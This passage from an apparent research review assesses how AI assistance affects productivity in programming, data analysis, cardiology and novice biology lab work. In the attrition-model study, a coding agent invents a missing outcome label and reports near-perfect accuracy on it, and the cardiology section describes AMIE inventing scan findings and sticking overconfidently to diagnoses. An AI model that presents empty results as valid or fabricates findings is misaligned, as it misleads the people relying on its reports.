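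Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Economics experts who read a description of the trial predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 percent, and machine learning experts who read it predicted 38 percent. The developers themselves had expected a cut of 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Programmers' own reports of how much faster AI makes them are therefore weak evidence.

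The time included any corrections a developer made after a colleague reviewed the code. This makes the result closer to a net gain or loss than the times from BCG or P&G, although it leaves out the reviewers' time.

The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. In the tasks where they could use AI and that researchers analysed from screen recordings, the developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Several complained that the AI did not know the unwritten rules of their project, and one compared it to a new contributor. The developers already had the knowledge the AI could offer, and had to correct its output when it lacked knowledge they had.

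For roughly the second half of the tasks, the developers also rated how familiar each one was, from "never done this type of task" to "expert". AI slowed them down more on the familiar tasks. It also slowed them down more on tasks they could do from memory than on tasks where they needed to look things up.

This breakdown is the most direct evidence that unfamiliarity matters, because it compares people within the same trial using the same tools. But developers were still slower with AI on unfamiliar tasks, though by less, and even those tasks belonged to projects they had known for years. Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate and warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

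The developers' comments are consistent with this. One who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes, said the job would have taken three more hours without AI. That may be right, but these developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them were wrong on average.

An older experiment found a large gain from a much weaker AI. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished 55.8 percent faster. METR's trial used a better AI but found a worse result, so the kind of work probably mattered more than the model. But the two experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the contrast to familiarity alone. For example, the web server was a small, new program that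 did not have to meet a large project's standards.

### Why METR's newer results are hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
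| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both later confidence intervals include zero effect. The larger problem is that developers who rely most on AI increasingly refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

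Those who did take part chose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If a trial of AI assistance loses the most enthusiastic users and the tasks on which AI helps most, its estimate of the time saved will be too low.

This is especially a problem for studying unfamiliar code, because programmers are likely to dread tasks they don't know how to do. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

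Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent wrote their code, so they could not say how long the task had taken. Becker and colleagues believe that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026, but consider the trial very weak evidence of how much.

A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing developers and tasks. It estimated a speed-up of 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent for METR's data overall, but used assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

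METR has also tried methods that do not require people to work without AI, and these give much higher estimates. METR (2026) examined records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that they did the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but treats this as a soft upper limit on their true gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

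The difference between speed and value matters for unfamiliar work. With AI, a researcher who has never built an interactive dashboard can make one in an hour. She may gain little from it if she did not need a dashboard, even if building it alone would have taken her a week. METR's staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed.

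The newest experiment avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that gives an AI model extra training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment does not measure the total gain from AI or show whether that gain depends on familiarity with the code. But if a newer model can nearly halve the time, the figures from 2025 are a poor guide to how much current systems help.

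### AI-written code on GitHub

Experiments like these follow a few dozen people for a few hours or months. In a January 2026 study in *Science*, Daniotti and three co-authors instead examined more than 30 million contributions that about 160,000 programmers made between 2019 and 2024 to Python projects on GitHub, a site where people store and share code.

GitHub does not record whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code, so the researchers trained a program to tell the difference. They began with functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) that people had written, mostly in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. They had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. This gave them pairs of functions that did much the same thing, one written by a person and one by an AI.

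Given one human-written and one AI-written function, the detector trained on these examples would rate the AI-written one as more likely to come from AI about 96 percent of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from people's real conversations with AI. Such errors probably make the estimated effects too small, because they make heavy and light AI users look more alike.

By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. The researchers estimated the effect on output by comparing each American programmer's work across quarters, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to the 29 percent average was associated with 3.6 percent more *commits* (saved sets of changes) and 2.7 percent more new combinations of libraries, which suggests that programmers were trying kinds of work they had not done before. The increase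 in new combinations hardly changed when the researchers counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so it does not seem to come from AI inserting obscure ones.

Experienced programmers accounted for almost all of these gains. Their commits rose by 6.2 percent, while the researchers found no significant effect among early-career programmers. Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for veterans. Co-author Johannes Wachs told Corvinus University of Budapest that "the gap is widening, not closing" (*Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge*, 2026).

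By contrast, the least skilled customer-support agents gained most in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Those agents got quick feedback from customers, whereas a programmer on GitHub may not discover for months that her code is wrong. Daniotti and co-authors suggest that senior programmers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but they did not test this.

Nobody assigned these programmers to use AI, so the study cannot establish that AI caused the gains. Someone who starts a new project may write more code, try new libraries and use more AI in the same quarter. In the first version of *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that their method was not designed primarily to identify cause and effect. They found that the detector's false alarms in the years before AI coding tools did not predict output. This makes detector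 error a less likely explanation for the gains, but new projects could still explain them.

The study also counts contributions without measuring their quality or the hours spent on them. Programmers can use a new library without understanding it. The four people who had the AI write all their Trio code would have counted as moving into a new area, although they scored only 39 percent on the quiz.

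### Do gains grow with unfamiliarity?

AI assistance probably makes people who already program well more productive when they work with unfamiliar code. METR's familiarity ratings, the Trio pilot and the data on experienced GitHub programmers all support this, though each is weak evidence. The main Trio experiment is not strong evidence against it, because the participants knew similar libraries and may have saved time that the experiment was too small to detect.

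A better reason for doubt is that early-career programmers on GitHub showed no clear gain, even though much of what they do must be unfamiliar. A likely explanation is that not knowing a particular library increases the gain from AI, while not knowing how to program reduces it. An experienced programmer using a new library has a lot to look up, but she can run the AI's code, test it on awkward cases and recognise a suspicious result. A beginner has even more to look up but is worse at judging the AI's output.

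An example with invented numbers illustrates both effects. Suppose a programmer who knows a library can do a task in one hour, while a newcomer needs four because she spends three hours reading documentation and trying things that fail. AI can save the first programmer at most an hour. If the newcomer gets a draft from the AI and spends an hour and a half checking and correcting it, she saves two and a half hours.

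Suppose that one draft in four contains a serious error and that the newcomer misses half of these errors. One finished task in eight then contains a serious error. If each error later takes someone 20 hours to find and repair, this adds an average of two and a half hours per task, which cancels the newcomer's whole saving. The programmer who knows the library might catch nearly every error and so keep her smaller saving.

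The newcomer would also make mistakes without AI, so only the additional ones should count against it. A better model may make fewer errors than she would alone, improving both her speed and her accuracy. Colleagues may also catch what she misses, but the time they spend reduces the productivity gain. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code review had become a bottleneck for companies using coding agents.

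A direct test would give the same programmers tasks in their own projects and in other people's, allow AI on a random selection of those tasks, and track bugs in the resulting code over the following months. None of these researchers ran such a test. They also studied only people who already programmed, so their results apply even less to a marketer writing her first Python script than to a beginning programmer.

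Relying on AI may also leave programmers unfamiliar with a library. In the Trio experiment, AI users fell furthest behind on finding errors, the skill they would need to check the AI's code. Someone who has the AI write everything will probably find her next Trio task almost as unfamiliar as the first. AI could save her time again, but she would be little better at noticing when it was wrong.

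## Non-specialists supervising a data-analysis agent

The management consultants at BCG used a chat system, so they saw most of the analysis as it developed. A worker using an agent mainly gives instructions and judges the result. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported how well people do this inside and outside their own field. Most participants who produced a working model submitted one with a meaningless accuracy figure, and only two of the 20 participants recognised the problem.

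### Thirty minutes to predict who will leave

The participants were five designers, five product managers, five software engineers and five data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to prototype an *attrition model*, which predicts which employees will leave. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists, in which candidates had several days but no AI.

All participants used GitHub Copilot as an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in February as the company's latest model. They had to hand in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text, and it had to run from start to finish. In it, they had to recommend a method, show example predictions, and discuss what a company should consider before using their model. The researchers recorded participants thinking aloud as they worked, then asked them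 to explain what they had built.

Ma and colleagues compared experts with novices, grouping them by self-rated experience instead of job title. The eight experts included all five data scientists in the study, along with two product managers and an engineer. The 12 novices worked outside data science but were not new to the workforce. A quarter of the ratings concerned how often people used AI for data science, so someone who regularly gives analyses to an AI would count as more expert than her own skill warrants.

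### A model that predicts its own rule

Training a model to predict who will leave requires past examples of people who left and people who stayed. The column that records this outcome is called the *label*, and the workplace data in the study had none. RDocumentation's *pq_data*, which describes one version of the dataset, lists 73 columns, including after-hours work, email hours and the size of each person's internal network, but none that records who left. The task description given to participants included a notice that the label was missing and an instruction to deal with it.

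When the researchers gave the agent only the task description, it invented a label from some of the columns and trained a model to predict that label from the same columns. The model's accuracy was about 90 percent or higher.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the agent assumes that overworked, isolated people leave. It labels an employee a leaver if she works more than eight hours a week after hours and has fewer than 40 regular contacts, and labels everyone else a stayer. It then trains a model to predict these labels from both measures for thousands of employees. The model easily learns the two cutoffs, and the agent tests it on six new people. The last two columns show two possible sets of actual outcomes for these people, which the agent cannot see.

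| Employee | After-hours work per week | Regular contacts | Invented label | Model's prediction | Reality, version 1 | Reality, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 hours | 20 | leaves | leaves | left | stayed |
| Ben | 11 hours | 25 | leaves | leaves | left | stayed |
| Chloe | 10 hours | 60 | stays | stays | stayed | left |
| Dev | 3 hours | 15 | stays | stays | stayed | left |
| Ed | 2 hours | 70 | stays | stays | stayed | stayed |
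| Fay | 4 hours | 50 | stays | stays | stayed | stayed |

The predictions match the invented label for all six people, so the agent reports 100 percent accuracy in both versions. The model is right about everyone in version 1, but in version 2 it is right about only two people and misses everyone who left. A manager therefore can't tell from the reported accuracy whether the model works.

The invented label and the model's prediction are both calculated from an employee's data. The agent measures how often the two match, but the manager needs to know how often the prediction matches what the employee really did. Nobody can calculate that without a record of those actions.

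Several apparent repairs do not help. Testing the model on new employees fails because the agent labels them with the same rule. The agent might instead make the label from a risk score that combines the two columns, then delete the score, but the model can rebuild it from the columns. Ma and colleagues gave no credit for this repair. Flipping a random tenth of the labels would lower the accuracy to a more believable 90 percent or so without making it more informative.

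A sound notebook has to state that the label is simulated and that accuracy in predicting it is no evidence about real departures until the company supplies records of who left. It can also avoid predicting the label from the same data used to create it, for example by making the label from later weeks and predicting it from earlier ones. This tests whether people's current behaviour predicts their behaviour next month, but not whether it predicts resignations.

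The circular label is an extreme form of *data leakage*, in which a model's inputs contain information about the answer that would not be available in real use. The marketer's customer file probably records who cancelled, so her agent would not have to invent a label. But the file might also contain the date of each customer's final invoice, which the company fills in only after a cancellation. A model that used this column would look almost perfect on past customers and fail on current ones. Specialists make such mistakes too. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage errors, across 30 scientific fields.

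### Sounder or more complete

Two of the researchers graded the notebooks, starting from an AI model's grades and correcting them where necessary. The completeness grade covered the four required parts. The validity grade covered whether the notebook explained what the missing label implied, simulated a plausible one, avoided leakage and tested the model properly. The understanding score came from five questions, such as how the participant had made the label and which columns the model used.

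| Outcome | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average completeness | 44% | 58% |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Trained models with leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| People who recognised the circularity | 2 | 0 |

(The paper gives the gap in completeness as 14.6%. The two averages in the table follow from its scores for smaller groups, which show that the gap is in percentage points.)

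Eleven of the 15 notebooks with a trained model contained leakage, and none of the participants who submitted them noticed. The only two participants who recognised the problem were data scientists. Two novices submitted models without leakage, but neither recognised the risk, so they may have been lucky in what the agent produced.

Expertise did not help people who didn't check the agent's work. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. A data scientist with more than ten years in the job split the work among three sub-agents, chose not to inspect their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the result. He told the researchers that he usually worked this way. He may well have known what leakage was, but he could not use that knowledge without checking how the agent made the label.

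Expertise seemed to help those who looked. Four of seven experts could explain which columns their model used, compared with one of ten novices, and no novice scored above 60 percent on understanding. But experts' scores varied so much that chance could explain the difference between the two groups' average understanding scores (a rough calculation gives p = 0.12). The nine-point difference in validity is even less certain.

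### Finishing the notebook or understanding it

The seven participants with high understanding completed 30 percent of the notebook on average, while the 11 with low understanding completed 76 percent (p = 0.015). Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding. One data scientist answered every question correctly but completed an eighth of the notebook.

The most likely reason is that an agent writes code faster than a person can read it, so anyone who stops to follow the work falls behind. Ma and colleagues call this delay a "diligence tax". The scoring may also explain part of the trade-off, because the researchers seem to have left out questions about stages a participant had not reached, which left participants who had barely started with less to explain.

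The trade-off did not hold for everyone. The group averages imply that one product manager among the experts finished the whole notebook, and the researchers classed his session as ending in understanding. However, he was not one of the two people who recognised the circularity.

Slowing down did not reliably help non-specialists understand the analysis. One designer spent the session asking the agent about concepts such as how to handle employees who have not left yet but may leave later. He completed none of the required parts and could not recall the details afterwards.

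The novices' lead over experts in completeness on the attrition task might shrink or reverse if everyone had a few days. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 students with very different backgrounds through a graduate course in data science. Without AI, technically experienced students did better than the others on tasks of about 15 minutes, but the researchers detected no difference when students could use AI. On homework, where students could use AI and had about two weeks for each assignment, the technically experienced students earned higher grades. Experience with AI did not predict grades.

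### How people steered and reviewed the agent

Experts and novices tended to plan and review the work differently:

| Stage | What participants did | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pasted in the task description | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Planning | Asked questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Planning | Explored the data and broke up the problem | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |
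| Review | Looked over the result | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Review | Asked questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Review | Challenged and corrected the agent | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

(The review rows omit an engineer who refused to have the agent build a model.)

The four experts who challenged the agent had also explored the data before deciding what to build. One product manager plotted the data himself to check the agent's summary. A data scientist started with a simple model and planned to add complexity only once he could interpret the result. Another chose the most straightforward signal of attrition so he could keep track of the analysis. Novices more often let the agent define the problem and then approved its choices.

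These approaches were associated with validity scores about ten points higher, but, as in the Trio experiment, the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach.

Some novices asked the AI to check the work. An engineer had agents criticise one another's work, and a designer asked whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both notebooks were complete, but neither person caught the data leakage. The designer's question could not have exposed it, because a notebook can contain every required part and still report a meaningless accuracy figure.

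Two designers tried to read most of what the agent wrote, but both scored only 38 percent on validity. One of them said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

The researchers then tested reviewing skill separately by planting eight defects in a plan and a finished analysis of how employees used Copilot, and asking participants to review both without AI. Fourteen of the 20 participants objected that the analysis left out people who never used Copilot, which was clear from the text. Nobody, including the data scientists, noticed that the correlations between Copilot use and time spent on meetings and email were practically zero and that the written interpretation never mentioned this. Catching that required comparing the text with the numbers.

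A polished result may discourage such checks. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, which covered 9,830 conversations with Claude, found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context when the AI produced a finished item such as a document or an app. People may ask for finished items when the stakes are lower, so the polish may not be the cause.

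Better software can make an agent's work easier to supervise. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people, nine of whom had no expertise with agents, two 30-minute prediction tasks each. People produced a sound analysis in five of ten attempts when they saw only the agent's raw log, and in nine of ten with each of two interfaces that summarised the agent's steps and flagged suspicious ones. They usually acted on warnings with an obvious fix, such as testing the model in more than one way, but more often ignored warnings that required knowledge of the subject. An outsider could therefore probably act on a clear warning about a circular label, but might not know whether the assumptions behind a new label were reasonable.

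Knowledge of the subject can also make up for not following the code. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) observed ten biologists who used an agent to analyse their own tissue images. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing, but all ten inspected images to judge its work, for example by checking whether the cell boundaries it drew matched visible cells. The marketer could similarly check whether her model flags customers she knows are unhappy. Participants in the attrition task had nothing similar to check against because nobody knew who had left.

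### Trust raised confidence, not quality

Before the task, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data analysis and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those with more trust were later more confident in their notebooks (a correlation of 0.68) and felt more successful. Yet Ma and colleagues found no clear relationship between trust and how complete or valid the notebooks were. The designer with the least trust completed 63 percent of her notebook, more than the average participant, but rated her confidence in it at 1 out of 5.

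Trust may not have caused the confidence. Participants with more expertise also tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.51), and expertise could make people confident for other reasons. Either way, a manager cannot treat an outsider's confidence as a sign that the analysis is sound.

Novices also tended to overstate how closely they supervise AI. Before the session, participants rated their usual involvement on a five-step scale, from leaving the agent alone to constant involvement, and the researchers later rated each session on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Experts' ratings were about right on average. Some of the novices' gap may be due to the unfamiliar task, since they had rated their involvement in their normal jobs.

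### A small study with a deliberate trap

As with BCG's brand case, the researchers chose a task on which they knew the AI would fail by default, so the share of flawed notebooks (11 of 15) does not show how often non-specialists' analyses go wrong at work. Even for this task, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 45 to 92 percent. The participants all came from one company, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

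A few cases are enough, however, to show that the failure can happen. Competent professionals read in the task description that the label was missing, produced a notebook that looked finished, and did not realise that its main result was empty.

The study cannot show how much the agent helped, because nobody did the attrition task without it. A designer who had never built a model could hardly have finished such a notebook alone in half an hour, so the agent probably let her attempt much more than she could have alone. The researchers also did not grade notebooks that the agent had produced alone, so it is unclear whether the novices improved on its work. The 30-minute limit left little time for review, whereas at work a non-specialist could return to the notebook the next day or show it to a data scientist.

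Newer models still make related mistakes. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked AI systems to choose the inputs for a model that predicts, when a patient enters hospital, whether the patient will die there. The available data included information recorded only later, such as the length of the stay. Using such information is a mistake called leakage. With no instruction about timing, GPT-6 Astra made this mistake in all ten runs. When told to use only what was known at admission, it complied in all ten. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the mistake with or without the instruction, though the researchers tested it much less. A specialist would know to give that instruction, but an outsider who has never heard of leakage probably would not.

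## Doctors outside their subspecialty and novices in a laboratory

Most participants in the attrition task could not tell that their model's accuracy figure was meaningless. A doctor is better able to check AI advice about a neighbouring specialty, because she can compare it with the patient's test results and what she already knows about the disease. A novice in a laboratory has much less to compare the advice with, and also has to carry it out by hand.

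Two randomised trials published in February 2026 tested AI assistance, one with general cardiologists and the other with novices in a biology laboratory. The cardiologists, who already knew much of what their task required, made fewer serious errors with AI. The novices, who had far more to learn, were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks with it, although the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. Mistakes in both kinds of work can cause physical harm, but the cardiologists worked from past cases and the novices used low-risk materials.

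### General cardiologists and inherited heart disease

General cardiologists usually refer patients with a suspected inherited heart disease to a subspecialist, so they are working just outside their expertise when they manage such a patient themselves. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google, could help general cardiologists with these patients. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The researchers gave it web search, had it criticise and revise its own drafts, and used nine example cases to adapt it to the subspecialty.

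Nine general cardiologists at Stanford assessed 107 real patients referred to the university's centre for inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, using written test reports and raw data such as heart scans. One of the two, chosen at random, could also read an assessment by the AI system AMIE and ask it questions. One of three subspecialists then compared the two doctors' assessments without knowing which doctor had used AI.

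| Outcome, as a share of 107 cases | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subspecialist preferred this assessment overall | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Subspecialist preferred this management plan | 45.8% | 29.9% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

(In the other 20.6 percent of cases, the subspecialist had no overall preference.)

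The reductions in errors and omissions are the strongest results. Clinically significant errors appeared in 14 assessments with AMIE and 26 without it, about one fewer for every nine patients. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.033), and the difference in omissions is even less likely to be (p = 0.002).

The subspecialists preferred the AMIE-assisted assessment overall in 50 cases and the other one in 35. If AMIE made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about one time in eight. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02, which overstates the evidence. They seem to have tested only for a benefit and treated the two preference percentages as if they came from separate sets of cases.

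No subspecialists assessed the same patients themselves, so the cardiologists may still have performed well below specialist level. The subspecialists also did not rate AMIE's own assessments in this trial, so it is unclear how much the doctors added, or whether AMIE would have scored higher alone. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in *JAMA Network Open* in which doctors diagnosed invented cases about equally well with and without GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than either group.

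### How a cardiologist can check the advice

An earlier study suggests that AMIE and general cardiologists tend to make different mistakes. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), subspecialists rated assessments of 204 patients by three general cardiologists and by an earlier version of AMIE working alone. AMIE made clinically significant errors in 20.6 percent of cases and the cardiologists in 10.8 percent. Of the cardiologists' errors, 92 percent were omissions, such as a missed diagnosis or test, while about 65 percent of AMIE's were suggestions of care the patient might not need, mostly extra non-invasive tests.

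This difference makes AMIE's advice easier to use. A general cardiologist may not remember that an inherited disease calls for screening the patient's relatives, but she can recognise that this is sensible when AMIE suggests it. She can also often tell from her general training when another heart scan would be pointless. She therefore needs less knowledge to review AMIE's list than to write it.

The subspecialists' comments in the 2026 trial fit this explanation. They pointed out missing genetic or family screening ten times in the unassisted assessments and five times in the assisted ones. They mentioned missed or incorrect diagnoses at similar rates, seven times in the unassisted assessments and five times in the assisted ones. These counts are rough, because the comments were optional and a Google model sorted them, but they suggest that AMIE helped doctors more by catching omissions than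 by improving their diagnoses. The blinded ratings also showed no clear difference in diagnoses or referral decisions.

The cardiologists in the 2024 study revised their assessments after seeing AMIE's, and subspecialists preferred the revision in 63.7 percent of cases and the original in 3.4 percent. No doctor revised an assessment without AMIE, so some of that improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

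A cardiologist can also check AMIE's statements against the patient's records. In one case, AMIE reported an excess of muscular ridges inside the heart's main pumping chamber, which the scan report did not mention. AMIE withdrew the finding when the doctor questioned it. In another, AMIE concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of the heart's pumping strength must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the records and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, so both measurements were right. AMIE did not have the test dates, and a person with no medical training might not have thought to look for them.

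Some doctors complained that AMIE was overconfident and stuck to its diagnosis when they proposed a more plausible one. It also recommended treatments before anyone had confirmed a diagnosis.

The doctors reported clinically significant invented content in 7 of the 107 cases, or 6.5 percent, and minor inventions in two more. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually catch such content, but this count leaves out anything the doctors missed, and the researchers describe no independent check of AMIE's output. At least one assisted assessment mistakenly discussed a drug for a blockage that the patient did not have. The doctor may have got the idea from AMIE, since subspecialists in the 2024 study had criticised AMIE for recommending the same drug inappropriately.

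### Time savings came mostly from a few doctors

The doctors thought that AMIE saved them time in 50.5 percent of cases and delayed them in 18.7 percent. In 23.4 percent of cases, they estimated that it saved more than half their time. The researchers did not time the work, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's early-2025 trial with programmers showed.

The average also hides large differences between doctors. The supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* breaks down the answers by doctor, and the number of cases each one handled with AMIE follows from the percentages:

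| Doctor | Cases with AMIE | Saved time | Delayed | Clinically significant inventions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C7 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 17 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| C1 | 16 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| C3 | 19 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| C4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C8 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C6 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C5 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C9 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

(In the remaining cases, the doctor was not sure.)

Three doctors account for 38 of the 54 cases with a reported time saving. C7 reported saving time in every case and never found an invention. C9 reported a delay in seven of his ten cases and found three of the trial's seven clinically significant inventions. C9 may have had harder cases, or he may have checked AMIE's work more carefully, and nine doctors are too few to tell which. If he checked more carefully, some of the other doctors may have saved time by checking less.

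### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied a much larger knowledge gap. They tested whether AI could give untrained people practical laboratory skills, some of which could be misused. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were beginners rather than professionals from another occupation, although about half came from a biological field.

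From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, including YouTube, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Before starting, everyone received four hours of training in using language models.

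The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors checked whether each sample met a fixed standard, without knowing which group it came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With numbers this small, two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

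The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed to their being 2.6 times as likely, so the result is compatible with a large harm or a large benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

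### Signs of a smaller benefit

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
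| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each of these differences. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells (p = 0.059), where AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session or finished all the tasks early, 80 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of the others (p = 0.025). These p-values come from one-sided tests for a benefit, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of tasks.

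Even a real improvement in growing cells could have done little to raise the main outcome, the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Only 12 people with AI completed the DNA task, so at most 12 could have completed all three.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four harder tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step but one, which suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress. But these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

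After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a similar task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the range also includes no benefit.

### Written advice and manual skill

A cardiologist can use good written advice immediately because her own work is also written. If AMIE recommends screening the patient's relatives and she agrees, she can improve her plan by adding a sentence. A novice who reads that she must keep her cells free of contamination still has to learn how to move her hands, what healthy cells look like, and how to tell when something is starting to go wrong. Active Site compares this to the difference between memorising a driver's manual and driving.

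Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think AI was less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. The BCG consultants, by contrast, had become more confident in ChatGPT after using it. The novices may have lost confidence because dead cells are a clearer sign of failure than a plausible but wrong answer, although they also had eight weeks to find out what AI could not do for them.

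Another experiment found a larger benefit for novices when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices written questions and coding problems in biology. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent with only the internet to over 17 percent with language models as well, so even the assisted novices got most answers wrong. By these percentages, they were right about three and a half times as often as novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate because they report a ratio of odds.

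*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to laboratory biology faster than the physical ones. That is a reasonable reading, but the laboratory trial gives some evidence against a simple division between knowledge and manual skill. AI showed the clearest sign of a benefit in growing cells, which depends heavily on technique and on judging cells by eye. It did not improve participants' success rate in assembling DNA, which required them to choose the right pieces and materials from written information.

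The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to submit a correct one. An experienced biologist might have noticed the mistakes, but the novices, like the designers who supervised a data-analysis agent, often did not know enough to recognise them. Lack of manual skill made the work harder, but it does not explain this failure.

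Among people who had access to AI, those who used it most were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more photographs for it to examine.

### Why the two trials are hard to compare

The trials differed in much more than knowledge distance:

| | Cardiology trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI | One system, adapted to the subspecialty | A choice of general-purpose models |
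| People | Nine practising cardiologists | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
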